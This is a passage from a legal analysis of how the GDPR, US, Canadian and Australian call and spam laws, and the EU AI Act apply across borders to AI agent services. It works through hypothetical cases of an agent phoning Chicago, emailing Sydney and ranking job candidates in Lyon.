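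Even Clearview's narrow definition of monitoring would probably cover Ben, so a win for Clearview may not help him much. Its lawyers argued that monitoring requires someone to analyse or use the data, not just gather and index them. Ben's agent did that when it ranked the candidates. The British rulings don't bind French authorities, but the French regulator, the CNIL, also fined Clearview under the monitoring test.

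The answer might be different if Ben had asked only for the names and email addresses of engineers in Lyon, because that would look much more like the simple collection that the EDPB does not treat as monitoring. The behaviour must also take place in the EU, so a profile that covers ten years of work in Montreal and one in Lyon meets that condition only in part.

The profiles were public, but that does not help Ben. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, adopted in July 2026, apply to personal data from public websites. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they also treat technical signals, such as a file that asks crawlers to keep out, as relevant to what people could reasonably expect. But the draft covers only scraping to train generative AI, so recruiters have to work out for themselves how much applies to them.

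If Ben is monitoring, the GDPR covers the zone company too. Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope* explains that a processor outside the EU falls under the GDPR when a controller instructs it to do work related to monitoring people there. One of the EDPB's examples, which the Upper Tribunal relied on, is almost Ben's case. In it, the GDPR covers both a Canadian developer whose app monitors people in the EU and the American firm that maintains the app.

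Ben would then need a legal basis for using the profiles, and would normally have to tell the people in Lyon within a month that he had their profiles. If he hired whoever ranked first, he would also have to consider article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. The CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and a ranking of candidates could be treated the same way. The EU AI Act has a separate test, based on where people use a system's output. In practice, the people in Lyon will probably never find out that Ben's agent looked at their profiles unless he tells them.

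### Representatives in the EU

To make foreign companies easier to reach, article 27 of the GDPR requires a company covered by article 3(2) to appoint a representative in an EU country where some of the people whose data it uses live. The representative, which can be a law firm or a specialist company, receives letters from authorities and from people who want to use their rights.

The duty to appoint a representative has an exception for processing that is occasional, carries little risk and does not involve sensitive data on a large scale. Ben might try to rely on it for a single search, although automated ranking for jobs is not obviously low-risk. The zone company can't rely on it because it handles Ana's data every day. It needs a representative in the EU, and another in Britain if it has British customers.

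The duty to appoint a representative has not closed the gap, mainly because representatives are not liable for the companies they represent. In its 2018 draft guidelines, the EDPB said that authorities could fine representatives in the same way as the companies behind them. It dropped this from the final version a year later and accepted that a representative does not take over the company's liability. An English court came to the same conclusion in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), when a man sued the British representative of an American data company. The EDPB's change had a good practical reason, since few firms would take the job if they risked someone else's €20 million fine, but it left the representative as little more than a point of contact.

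Companies that ignore the GDPR also tend to ignore article 27, which requires them to appoint a representative in the EU, and the penalty is another fine abroad. In 2021 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €525,000 against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and phone numbers, for having no representative. That fine was as hard to collect as any other abroad. The Italian and Austrian authorities both ordered Clearview to appoint a representative, with no visible effect.

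Representatives are useful when a company intends to comply but is far away. If the zone company appointed one in Madrid, Ana could send her request in Spanish to a Spanish address. The AEPD could write to the representative too, but it would still have no one in Spain to collect a fine from.

### California's test

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers companies that do business in the state and collect personal information about its residents. The Act doesn't define "doing business", but lawyers generally assume that a company abroad can meet this test by selling to Californians online.

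The main difference from the GDPR is a size limit. A company is covered only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- Its annual revenue is above a threshold of roughly $26 million, which the state adjusts for inflation.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian consumers or households a year.
- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

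The Act protects California residents even while they are travelling, whereas article 3(2) of the GDPR protects people who are in the EU at the time, wherever they normally live. A Californian on holiday in Madrid could have rights under both. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not apply to a firm just because it monitors people's behaviour. If Ben's agent had ranked people in Los Angeles instead of Lyon, the Act would apply to his firm only if it did business in California and met one of the Act's three conditions. A small agent service would probably meet none of them, however closely its software profiled Californians, while article 3 of the GDPR has no minimum size.

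## Calls and messages: where the recipient is

The GDPR covers a company abroad only if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. Laws on unwanted calls and messages usually apply after a single call or email to a person in the country, wherever the sender is based and whether or not it was looking for customers there.

### How the statutes cover senders abroad

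The American ban on artificial voices is part of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). It applies to callers abroad if the recipient is physically in the United States, and the phone number is only evidence of that location. If a Spanish tourist answers her Spanish mobile in Chicago, the ban protects her. If the stranger in the running example had taken his Chicago phone on holiday to Madrid, the ban would probably not cover Ana's call, because neither he nor the caller would be in the United States. The ban has no exception for a caller who guesses the location wrongly.

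The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010 forbids transmitting false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. At first it bound only people in the United States. In 2018 Congress added the TCPA's phrase about callers abroad and extended the Act to any voice or text messaging service, according to the amendment notes on CounselStack, a legal database. An agent service that displays Ana's real number in Madrid complies with the Act. Because people are more likely to answer a local call, a service might display an invented Chicago number instead. That would be a risk, although getting someone to answer the phone is not obviously fraud or harm.

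The American statute on commercial email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. It covers messages to a "protected computer", a term from the federal hacking statute for any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication". Nearly every computer on the internet in the United States qualifies. Computers abroad also qualify if their use affects American commerce or communication, and many may meet that test.

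Canada's anti-spam law, in force since 2014, applies only if "a computer system located in Canada is used to send or access" the message. Australia's Spam Act 2003 covers commercial messages with an "Australian link". A message has this link if the device that opens it is in Australia, the account holder is there when she opens it, the message originates there, or the person who sent or authorised it is there. The Act therefore still covers an Australian company that hires a foreign firm to email customers in Peru.

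The EU's 2002 e-privacy directive has no comparable clause on senders abroad. It applies to communications services on public networks in the EU, and each member state enforces its own version. An email to someone in Lyon travels over a French network, so France has a good argument that its version applies. The GDPR covers most cases the directive might not, because a company that emails an advertisement to a person in Lyon normally uses her personal data to offer her something there. A proposed regulation would have expressly tied the e-privacy rules to users in the EU, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003, which implemented the directive, also have no express clause on foreign senders.

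The Canadian and Australian laws also cover messages sent from within the country to people abroad, so a server's location can matter here in a way it doesn't for contracts. If the zone company moved its mail servers from the United States to Montreal, Canadian law would cover every advertisement it sent, including those to Sydney. The law of the recipient's country would still apply wherever the servers were.

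The laws differ more in what they require of the sender:

| Law | Consent | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|
| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Prior express consent for an artificial voice on a call to a mobile | $500 per call to the person called, or $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing |
| US Truth in Caller ID Act | Not relevant, since the Act concerns false caller ID | $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation |
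| US CAN-SPAM Act | None, but the email needs an accurate sender, a postal address and a way to opt out | More than $50,000 per email |
| Canada's anti-spam law | Express or implied | C$10 million per violation for a company, C$1 million for an individual |
| Australia's Spam Act | Express, or inferred from conduct and relationships | For a company with no record, 100 penalty units per message, up to 2,000 units a day |
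| EU e-privacy directive | Prior consent for marketing emails and automated marketing calls to individuals, except emails to existing customers about similar products | Set by each country |
| UK 2003 regulations | Much the same as in the EU | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A marketing email that complies with American law can be illegal in the other countries, since only the United States lets a company email strangers until they object. American law can be stricter about calls, because its rule for mobiles applies whatever the call is about. The European rules cover only marketing, so Ana could have her agent call a stranger in Lyon about a private errand without breaching them.

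### Who makes a call that software places

The TCPA's ban applies to anyone who "makes" a call, but the Act doesn't define that word. The main test for who makes a call is in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2015), an order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone service. The order dealt with 21 petitions, some from companies whose apps sent text messages for users.

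A person makes a call by taking the steps necessary to physically place it, or by being "so involved in the placing of a specific telephone call" that the law should treat them as having started it. The FCC looks at all the circumstances. In the app cases, it focused on who decided whether to send a message, to whom, when, and with what content.

YouMail sent automatic text replies to people who left voicemails for its users. Users switched the replies on, chose which groups of callers would get them and could write the message. YouMail added a link to its website, but that contribution was too small to make YouMail the caller.

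The FCC treated Glide, a video messaging app, as the caller in one situation. A complaint said the app automatically texted an invitation to everyone in a user's address book unless the user opted out. The user then had no discernible role in choosing the recipients or the words.

TextMe was a closer case. It also sent invitations it had written to advertise its own app, but the user had to tap a button to invite friends, select all of them or particular ones, and tap again to send. The FCC was concerned that TextMe controlled the content. It still decided that the user was the caller, because the user's choices of whom to invite and when to send effectively programmed the company's dialling system.

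The FCC applied the same reasoning to collect calls, which the recipient pays for. It held that the person who supplies the number and controls the conversation, not the phone company, makes the call, even though the company connects it and plays a recorded announcement first.

A platform can lose this protection. Under the 2015 order, knowingly letting clients use the platform for unlawful calls, or wilfully helping them falsify caller ID, counts against the provider. A provider that is not the caller may still be liable for a call. In a 2013 ruling about the satellite television company Dish Network, the FCC accepted that a business can be liable under ordinary agency law for calls that a telemarketer makes on its behalf.

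EPIC's *ACA International v. FCC (2015 TCPA Order Litigation)*, a privacy group's account of the court challenge to the order, lists the disputed points, such as what counts as an autodialler. In 2018 a federal appeals court set aside the FCC's broad definition, which had covered equipment that could merely be turned into an autodialler. The test of who makes a call was not part of that case, and courts kept using it. In March 2025, for example, a federal court in New Hampshire refused to dismiss a lawsuit over robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. The National Law Review quotes the FCC's test as the guidance on who "initiates" a call.

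Claimants have begun to sue the suppliers of AI models. In *Lowry v. OpenAI*, a consumer in Virginia seeks to hold OpenAI directly liable for texts that Fresh Start Group sent through numbers from Twilio, a communications provider. The proposed class includes everyone on the national do-not-call list who received marketing written on an OpenAI platform without having agreed to receive it from OpenAI. TCPAWorld's *OpenAI liable for robocalls texts* (2025), a law blog post, puts the theoretical exposure at more than a trillion dollars over four years. The figure is based on treating OpenAI as the caller whenever a customer uses its model to call or text someone illegally. That assumption looks weak under the 2015 test, since a model supplier usually picks neither the recipients nor the time. The claim would be stronger if the supplier knew about the unlawful use and allowed it to continue.

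### AI voices

The TCPA doesn't define "artificial voice" either, but the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) held that current AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". The FCC also held that the Act allows no exception for technology that claims to be as good as a live agent. It thus rejected an argument that companies selling AI callers could make, that Congress in 1991 was thinking of recorded messages and that software which listens and replies is closer to a human caller. No commenter opposed the FCC's conclusion.

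Some call centres used "soundboards", with which a live employee plays recorded clips in response to what the other person says. In 2020 the FCC ruled that having an employee choose the clips didn't make the call lawful, and in 2024 it applied the same reasoning to AI. Listening to her agent's call and approving each reply would probably not help Ana, since the stranger would still hear a synthetic voice.

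The 2024 ruling has three practical consequences for an agent service:

- The caller needs the recipient's consent, which under the FCC's rules must be in writing for a marketing call.
- The message must begin by clearly identifying the business or person responsible for the call.
- A marketing call must also give the recipient a way to opt out.

The ban covers mobiles and, with more exceptions, residential landlines. It doesn't cover ordinary business landlines, so an agent may call a restaurant's landline without consent to book a table. It does cover a mobile that a plumber uses for business, but the FCC has held since 1992 that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect agreed to be called on it, unless they have said otherwise.

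### McLaughlin and the position in late 2026

Courts hearing TCPA cases used to treat FCC rulings as binding in most circumstances. Under the Hobbs Act, a federal law, challenges to FCC orders go directly to the appeals courts, and many judges concluded from this that a trial court could not question an order in an ordinary lawsuit.

The Supreme Court rejected that view on 20 June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued over unsolicited fax advertisements and lost most of its case after the FCC ruled that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Hobbs Act does not bind trial courts to an agency's reading of a statute. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, trial courts must instead interpret the law themselves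 and give the agency's view "appropriate respect". This applies even when the time for challenging the order has passed. The law firm alert *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (Gibson Dunn, 2025) quotes Justice Kavanaugh's opinion that courts may independently assess "whether an agency's interpretation of the relevant statute is correct".

A judge in Chicago is therefore free to disagree with the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices, but probably wouldn't. In ordinary English, a computer-generated voice is artificial, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) also concludes that callers using AI voices still need consent.

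*McLaughlin* matters more for the question of who makes a call. The word "make" is open to several readings, and the FCC drew the distinctions between YouMail, TextMe and Glide, which are not in the statute. A company that built its product to resemble TextMe can no longer be sure that a court will follow the FCC, and a claimant can't count on the Glide finding either.

Courts have already moved away from the FCC on other points. Three decisions from 2026 matter for an agent service:

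- **Texts.** On 14 July the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two other states, held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a "telephone call" in private lawsuits under the do-not-call provision. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"* explains one of the court's reasons: the provision dates from 1991, and nobody sent a text until 1992.
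- **How the call begins.** In January the Ninth Circuit ruled against a man who had received a text with a video attached from the Republican National Committee. It held that a text is a call under the separate provision on artificial voices, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026) reports. But that provision covers only calls that someone begins with an artificial or recorded voice, so the speech in the video didn't count.
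- **Written consent.** A federal court in Maryland rejected the FCC's requirement of written consent to marketing calls, according to a survey of cases by the law firm Kelley Drye.

After the Ninth Circuit's decision, an agent service might be tempted to have the user say hello and then hand the conversation to the software. That might work in the western states the court covers, though a judge could well treat a two-second greeting as a trick. Courts elsewhere, such as those in Chicago, don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

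The FCC has also loosened its own rules. Until recently, a person who had consented to automated calls could withdraw that consent by any reasonable means, such as telling the caller. Under an order released on 1 October 2026, a caller may name a single method, such as pressing a key, and disregard requests made in other ways if it has disclosed the method clearly. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 25 November. The change suits old recorded messages, which couldn't understand a spoken request to stop, but is harder to justify for an AI agent that can.

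The FCC may loosen its rules for political calls. Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked it to let political organisations use recorded or AI voices on calls to mobiles without consent, within limits on the number of calls and with a way to opt out. The group argued that such calls could reach voters in more languages and improve polling, according to Swenson's Associated Press report, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which opposed the request, warned of "a huge opportunity for abuse". The FCC had not ruled by 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Approval would not affect Ana, whose call was not political.

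### The call to Chicago

Ana's call (act 3) falls under the TCPA because the stranger's mobile rang in Chicago. The call was private, but that is no defence for calls to mobiles. The stranger had not agreed to the call, and if that were in doubt, the caller would have to prove his consent. Having his number in her phone would not help Ana. The FCC decided in the Glide case that a number in someone's contact list is not evidence of consent, because whoever has the number might have got it from a third party. If the stranger had given Ana his number without telling her not to call, that would normally count as consent to a non-marketing call.

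Who made the call depends on what Ana told her agent. If she gave it the stranger's number and told it to ring him at once about a flat he was letting, she chose the recipient, the time and the subject, and the software chose only the words. That is close to TextMe, so under the FCC's test she made the call. If she instead asked the agent to find her a flat in Chicago, it might have searched the listings, picked the stranger and rung him at a time it chose. Ana would then have made none of the choices that counted in TextMe, and the zone company would look much more like Glide.

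The second kind of instruction is the main attraction of an AI agent, so the better these products become at working alone, the more often the company will count as the caller. The zone company wrote the software that picked the stranger, just as Glide wrote the software that texted its users' contacts. One could object that the zone company had never heard of the stranger and so hardly "chose" him in the way that Glide decided to text every contact, but Glide didn't know the people in its users' address books either.

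Even where Ana gave the number, the stranger has an argument against the company. The call was unlawful only because it used an artificial voice, which the company's default settings supplied. The company also knows that customers have its agents ring mobiles, and the FCC counts knowingly permitting unlawful calls against a platform. The company would answer that the FCC held the user responsible for TextMe's invitations, even though TextMe supplied the dialling system and the wording. After *McLaughlin* a court could accept either argument. The stranger would do best to sue both Ana and the company. If he won against Ana alone, she could try to recover the money from the company, which had let her place an illegal call with a short instruction and had not warned her.

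In either case he could claim at least $500, even if Ana didn't know the rule, because the Act doesn't require fault. Her ignorance might save her from triple damages. The agent should also have begun the call by naming whoever was responsible for it. Other laws govern whether it could record the stranger. The Truth in Caller ID Act applies only if the agent displayed a false number in order to defraud or harm him.

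If the agent had sent him a text instead, he would probably have no federal claim. A text doesn't use an artificial voice, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision the autodialler ban covers only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, which Ana's agent didn't need. The do-not-call provision covers only repeated solicitations, and in Illinois it no longer allows private lawsuits over texts.

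### The emails to Sydney

Ben's 200 advertisements (act 4) have an Australian link because the recipients opened them in Sydney. The Spam Act has an exception for senders who didn't know about the link and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. Ben can't use it, since he asked for recipients in Sydney.

He also needed the recipients' consent, which can be implied under Australian law. Someone who conspicuously publishes a work email address, without a notice refusing unsolicited messages, is taken to consent to messages relevant to that work. If Ben sells drill bits and his agent took the addresses from the websites of 200 Sydney builders, the emails may all be lawful. Emails selling holidays would not be, because holidays aren't relevant to a builder's work. Ben would have to produce evidence of consent, so the agent should keep a copy of each page where it found an address.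 Each email must also identify the business that authorised it and include a working way to unsubscribe.

Deciding who is liable is simpler than for the call to Chicago, because the Act applies to anyone who sends a message or causes someone else to send it. Ben's firm caused the agent to send the emails, and the zone company can be liable for sending them. The Act exempts a company that merely supplies a telecommunications service, but a service that finds the recipients and writes the advertisement does far more than that. CAN-SPAM similarly exempts the automatic handling of an email if another person identified the recipients or provided their addresses, so the zone company would have a much better defence under it if Ben had uploaded a list.

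For a company with no record of violations, the maximum fine is 100 penalty units per message, capped at 2,000 units per day. A unit was worth A$330 in 2025. If Ben's firm sent all 200 emails on one day without any recipient's consent, the limit at that rate would be A$660,000, or an average of A$3,300 per email. If the agent had sent 100 on Monday and 100 on Tuesday, the limit would double.

American law may also apply because the emails left from servers in the United States, though a builder's laptop in Sydney probably doesn't affect American commerce. Ben could comply easily by putting a postal address and an unsubscribe link in each email, and the Australian rules already require most of that.

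Ben typed his instructions on a laptop in Toronto, so the Canadian authorities could argue that he used a computer in Canada to send the emails, even though the zone company's software sent them from American servers. If they are right, his firm faces a penalty of up to C$10 million per violation. But the Canadian regulations exempt a message if the sender reasonably believes that the recipient will open it in a country on an official list, which includes Australia, and if the message complies with that country's spam law. So if Ben had consent under Australian law, he has probably complied with Canadian law as well, and if he didn't, he may have broken both.

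## The EU AI Act: where a system is marketed and where its output is used

Laws on calls and emails apply to each message, but the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to AI systems as products, much as other EU laws apply to toys and lifts. Most of the Act's duties fall on the company that markets the system. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation, sets demanding rules for a list of "high-risk" uses, and requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed some of these rules.

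### Agents as AI systems

The Act does not define an AI agent. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that an agent meets every part of this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents".

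An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. Adding an interface turns the model into a system. The American supplier therefore has duties for the model, and the zone company has duties for the agent it builds on it.

### Who the Act covers

Three provisions of *Article 2* matter most for an agent service. The Act covers:

- providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service there, wherever they are established;
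- deployers that are established or located in the EU;
- providers and deployers outside the EU, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

The zone company is a provider, and its sale to Ana brings it under the Act even though it is registered in Próspera. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance treats an online offer as made on the EU market if the seller directs its activities to a member state. The same idea decides whether Ana keeps her Spanish consumer rights, so the same evidence counts for both questions.

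Ana lives in Madrid and uses an AI system, but she is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 2 also exempts individuals from the Act's obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes. If she used the agent to look for clients for a translation business, she would be a deployer in Spain. Either way, the company that sells her the agent keeps its duties as provider.

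### "Used" and "intended to be used"

The rules on marketing and on deployers in the EU follow ordinary product safety law. Bartylla writes in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that the rule on output is new and that it covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. The American supplier therefore comes under the Act only if it places its model on the EU market, which the large suppliers do.

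The preamble explains the reason for the output rule with an example in the European Commission's *Recital 22*. A company in the EU hires a firm abroad for work that involves a high-risk AI system. The foreign firm runs the system on data from the EU and sends back the result. Nobody has sold or used the system in the EU, so the Act would not apply without the output rule. To prevent such circumvention, the recital extends the Act to foreign providers and deployers "to the extent" that the output "is intended to be used in the Union". Article 2 does not mention intention.

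*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, by the lawyers Hickman and Harper, gives an example in which article 2 and the recital lead to different results. A British design company uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On a literal reading of article 2, the Act now applies to the designer, who knew nothing about France. Even a contract that prohibited use in the EU would not help if the customer broke it. Under the recital's wording, the designer would be outside the Act. Hickman and Harper argue that the GDPR is less harsh because it covers a foreign company only if the company aimed some of its activity at the EU.

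EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but not to contradict it, and it is debatable whether applying the recital's intention requirement would interpret the article or contradict it. The European Commission's questions and answers on transparency repeat the article's wording and do not mention intention. Bartylla reports that the European Parliament had put the intention requirement in the operative text, and that it ended up in a recital after the final negotiations. He thinks the relevant intention is the user's, since a provider generally has no interest in what happens to the output, and that the user's knowledge that the output will be used in the EU should be enough. He would also exempt a provider that has done everything reasonable to keep its outputs out of the EU, for example by building warnings into the system.

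That exemption would suit the maker of an image generator better than an agent service. The designer's software produced a file that other people took to France, but an agent often delivers its own output, so the company running it has a record of what it sent and to whom.

### A ranking of people in Lyon, read in Toronto

In act 5, Ben's agent ranked people in Lyon as candidates for a job. Suppose the job is in Toronto, Ben's firm has no office in Europe, and he reads the ranking at his desk. The Act already covers the zone company because the company sells the same agent in Spain. It is less clear whether the Act covers Ben's firm, which is a deployer in Canada. The same doubt would apply to the zone company if it had no EU customers.

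The ordinary meaning of "used" favours Ben. A ranking is a recommendation, and people use a recommendation where they act on it. Ben reads the list, chooses a candidate and hires her in Toronto. In the recital's example the result goes back to a company in the EU, but Ben sends nothing back. Another provision of article 2 applies the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union", so the drafters could have referred to affected people in the output rule too. If that rule already covered every system that affects someone in the EU, the word "used" would add nothing.

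Someone in Lyon might rely directly on that provision about affected persons. Bartylla doubts this would work, because the Parliament's draft limited the provision to systems marketed or put into service in the EU, and he sees no evidence that the negotiators meant to drop the limit when they changed the wording.

The better argument against Ben is that the output rule is meant to protect people located in the EU (Recital 22), and the people on his list live in Lyon. One of them could lose a job because the software misread her profile, wherever Ben was sitting. If reading the results abroad put a recruiter outside the Act, a firm just across the Swiss border could rank French applicants with a system that no French firm could lawfully use.

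Bartylla considers a similar case, in which a company's headquarters outside the EU evaluates applicants for a job in the EU. He rejects a general test of whether people in the EU face a risk. If a system controls conditions in a physical place, such as the temperature of a server farm, he would ask where the place is. If another EU law already addresses much the same risks, he would use that law's territorial limits. For the remaining systems, he would ask where the affected person is.

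Ranking candidates involves personal data, so on this approach Ben's case would depend on article 3 of the GDPR. If he is monitoring the people in Lyon, which is fairly likely, the output would count as used in the EU even though nobody there sees it. This would spare Ben from working out two separate tests, but it stretches the word "used" a long way and makes the AI Act depend on the unsettled meaning of "monitoring". On the present wording, a court would more likely hold that a ranking read in Toronto, for a job in Toronto, is not used in the EU. No court appears to have decided the point.

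### Rejections sent to Lyon, and a job in Lyon

Small changes to the facts could reverse that answer. Suppose the agent emails a rejection to everyone it ranked low. The system generated the emails, and people read them in Lyon, as Ben intended, so the output is used in the EU under the wording of both the article and the recital. Ben could argue that the Act covers the emails but not the ranking, because the recital applies the Act only "to the extent" that output is meant for the EU. This argument is weak because the emails do little more than announce the ranking's result.

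If Ben is hiring for an office in Lyon, the ranking helps decide who works in France, and even a narrow reading of "used" should cover it. The output rule may not be needed, because an office with staff in Lyon probably makes his firm a deployer established in the EU. If the office belongs to a separate French company that asked the Toronto firm to find candidates, the facts are close to the recital's example.

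A harder case resembles the Moroccan logo example. Ben fills the job in Toronto and, six months later, gives the list to a business partner in Paris who is looking for engineers. If a court reads Article 2 literally, it now covers Ben's firm. Under the recital it does not, as long as Ben had not planned to share the list when he ordered the ranking.

### Duties and dates

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. These are the dates that matter for an agent service:

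| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of suppliers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems marketed before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
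| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

#### Disclosure

A provider must design a system that interacts directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI. *Art. 50 AI Act*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, makes a general exception only where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission lists AI agents among the systems covered. An agent that phones a restaurant in Lyon must identify itself, because a realistic voice is not obviously a machine. It must also do so when it chats with a shop's staff, but not when it places an order on the shop's website with no person at the other end.

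The duty concerns the design of the product, and the article does not limit it to people in the EU. Read literally, it would cover Ana's call to Chicago, because the zone company markets the calling agent in Spain. The company could reply that the Act exists to protect people in the EU, and that it may switch the notice off for American numbers. That argument has some merit, but switching the notice off would be an odd business decision, since American rules already require the caller to say who is responsible for an artificial voice call.

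#### Recruitment

AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people are on the Act's high-risk list. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but never those that profile people, so a system for ranking candidates remains high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and, before marketing the system, assess whether it complies. If the Act covered Ben, he would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. He would also have to tell the people in Lyon that he had used it on them.

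The zone company sells a general assistant and may never have considered recruitment, but it could still be the provider of a high-risk system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including its instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the zone company advertised an agent that "handles your hiring", forbidding hiring in its terms would therefore not keep the system out of the high-risk category.

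If the company did exclude recruitment properly and Ben used the agent for it anyway, he could become the provider. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its new provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help the new one with documentation and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

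None of these high-risk duties applies to a ranking made in December 2026. They may not apply to the same agent in 2028 either, because a system marketed before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. That exemption helps the maker of a product that rarely changes more than it helps an agent service. If the zone company moved its agent to a newer model with new abilities, an authority could well treat that as a significant change.

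#### Authorised representatives

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it makes a high-risk system available there. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82* explains that the authorities must always be able to get the information they need about a system's compliance from someone established in the EU. The duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*. Providers of general-purpose models have a similar duty, which already applies.

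The GDPR also requires representatives, but they are not liable for the companies they represent. Friedl (2025), a lawyer, points out that the AI Act, by contrast, counts representatives as "operators" and that authorities can fine them too. A representative must also give up the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations. A careful law firm in Madrid may therefore want to see the zone company's documentation before accepting the job.

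Friedl writes that if a provider appoints no authorised representative and doesn't correct this, the authorities must restrict or prohibit the system and can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies. If the zone company had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €60,000.

The duty to appoint a representative applies to providers that make a system available on the EU market. On that wording, it does not cover a provider that comes under the Act only because someone used its output in the EU, although authorities would find such a provider the hardest to contact.

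### Restructuring to stay outside the Act

Companies have a financial reason to look for gaps like this. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) cite estimates in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. They study "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They found little evidence so far of companies doing this with the AI Act, so their examples are hypotheses supported by parallels from other fields. For example, Chrysler designed a small car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

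Three of their techniques concern the Act's reach abroad:

1. A company runs its AI outside the EU and gives the results to a person there, who makes the decision that affects people in the EU. The company then argues that the EU received a human decision and not the output of an AI system.
2. Ordinary rule-based software takes the place of that person. In their example, several AI models label a video, a simple program outside the EU merges the labels into one, and only the merged label reaches European users.
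3. A company moves its servers out of the EU.

Ben could easily use the human version by reading the ranking in Toronto, making up his own mind and writing the rejections to Lyon himself. Yew and colleagues accept that recital 22 was meant to stop circumvention, but note that a human decision between the AI's ranking and the emails makes it harder to say that an AI produced what arrives in the EU. A court could look at how much Ben really decided, as the CJEU did with lenders who rely on credit scores. If he copied the ranking into his emails without reading any of the profiles, his involvement shouldn't count for much.

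The technique is far less useful to an agent service than to a recruiter, because customers pay for an agent that acts without a person approving each step. If an employee in Próspera approved every call to Lyon, the product would be slow and expensive, and people in Lyon would still hear a synthetic voice.

Moving servers does very little to avoid the Act, because none of the main provisions of article 2 depends on where the computers are. Yew and colleagues give a similar example from a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Google argued that its conduct had taken place on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case and focused on the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from the state.

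### Criticism of the Act's fit with agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits older kinds of AI better than agents. Its rules assume that a system has clear boundaries when it comes to market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the supplier and the user have distinct roles. An agent picks its own tools and steps, so its risks vary with what users ask it to do. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which presupposes a right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so no single decision is clearly correct.

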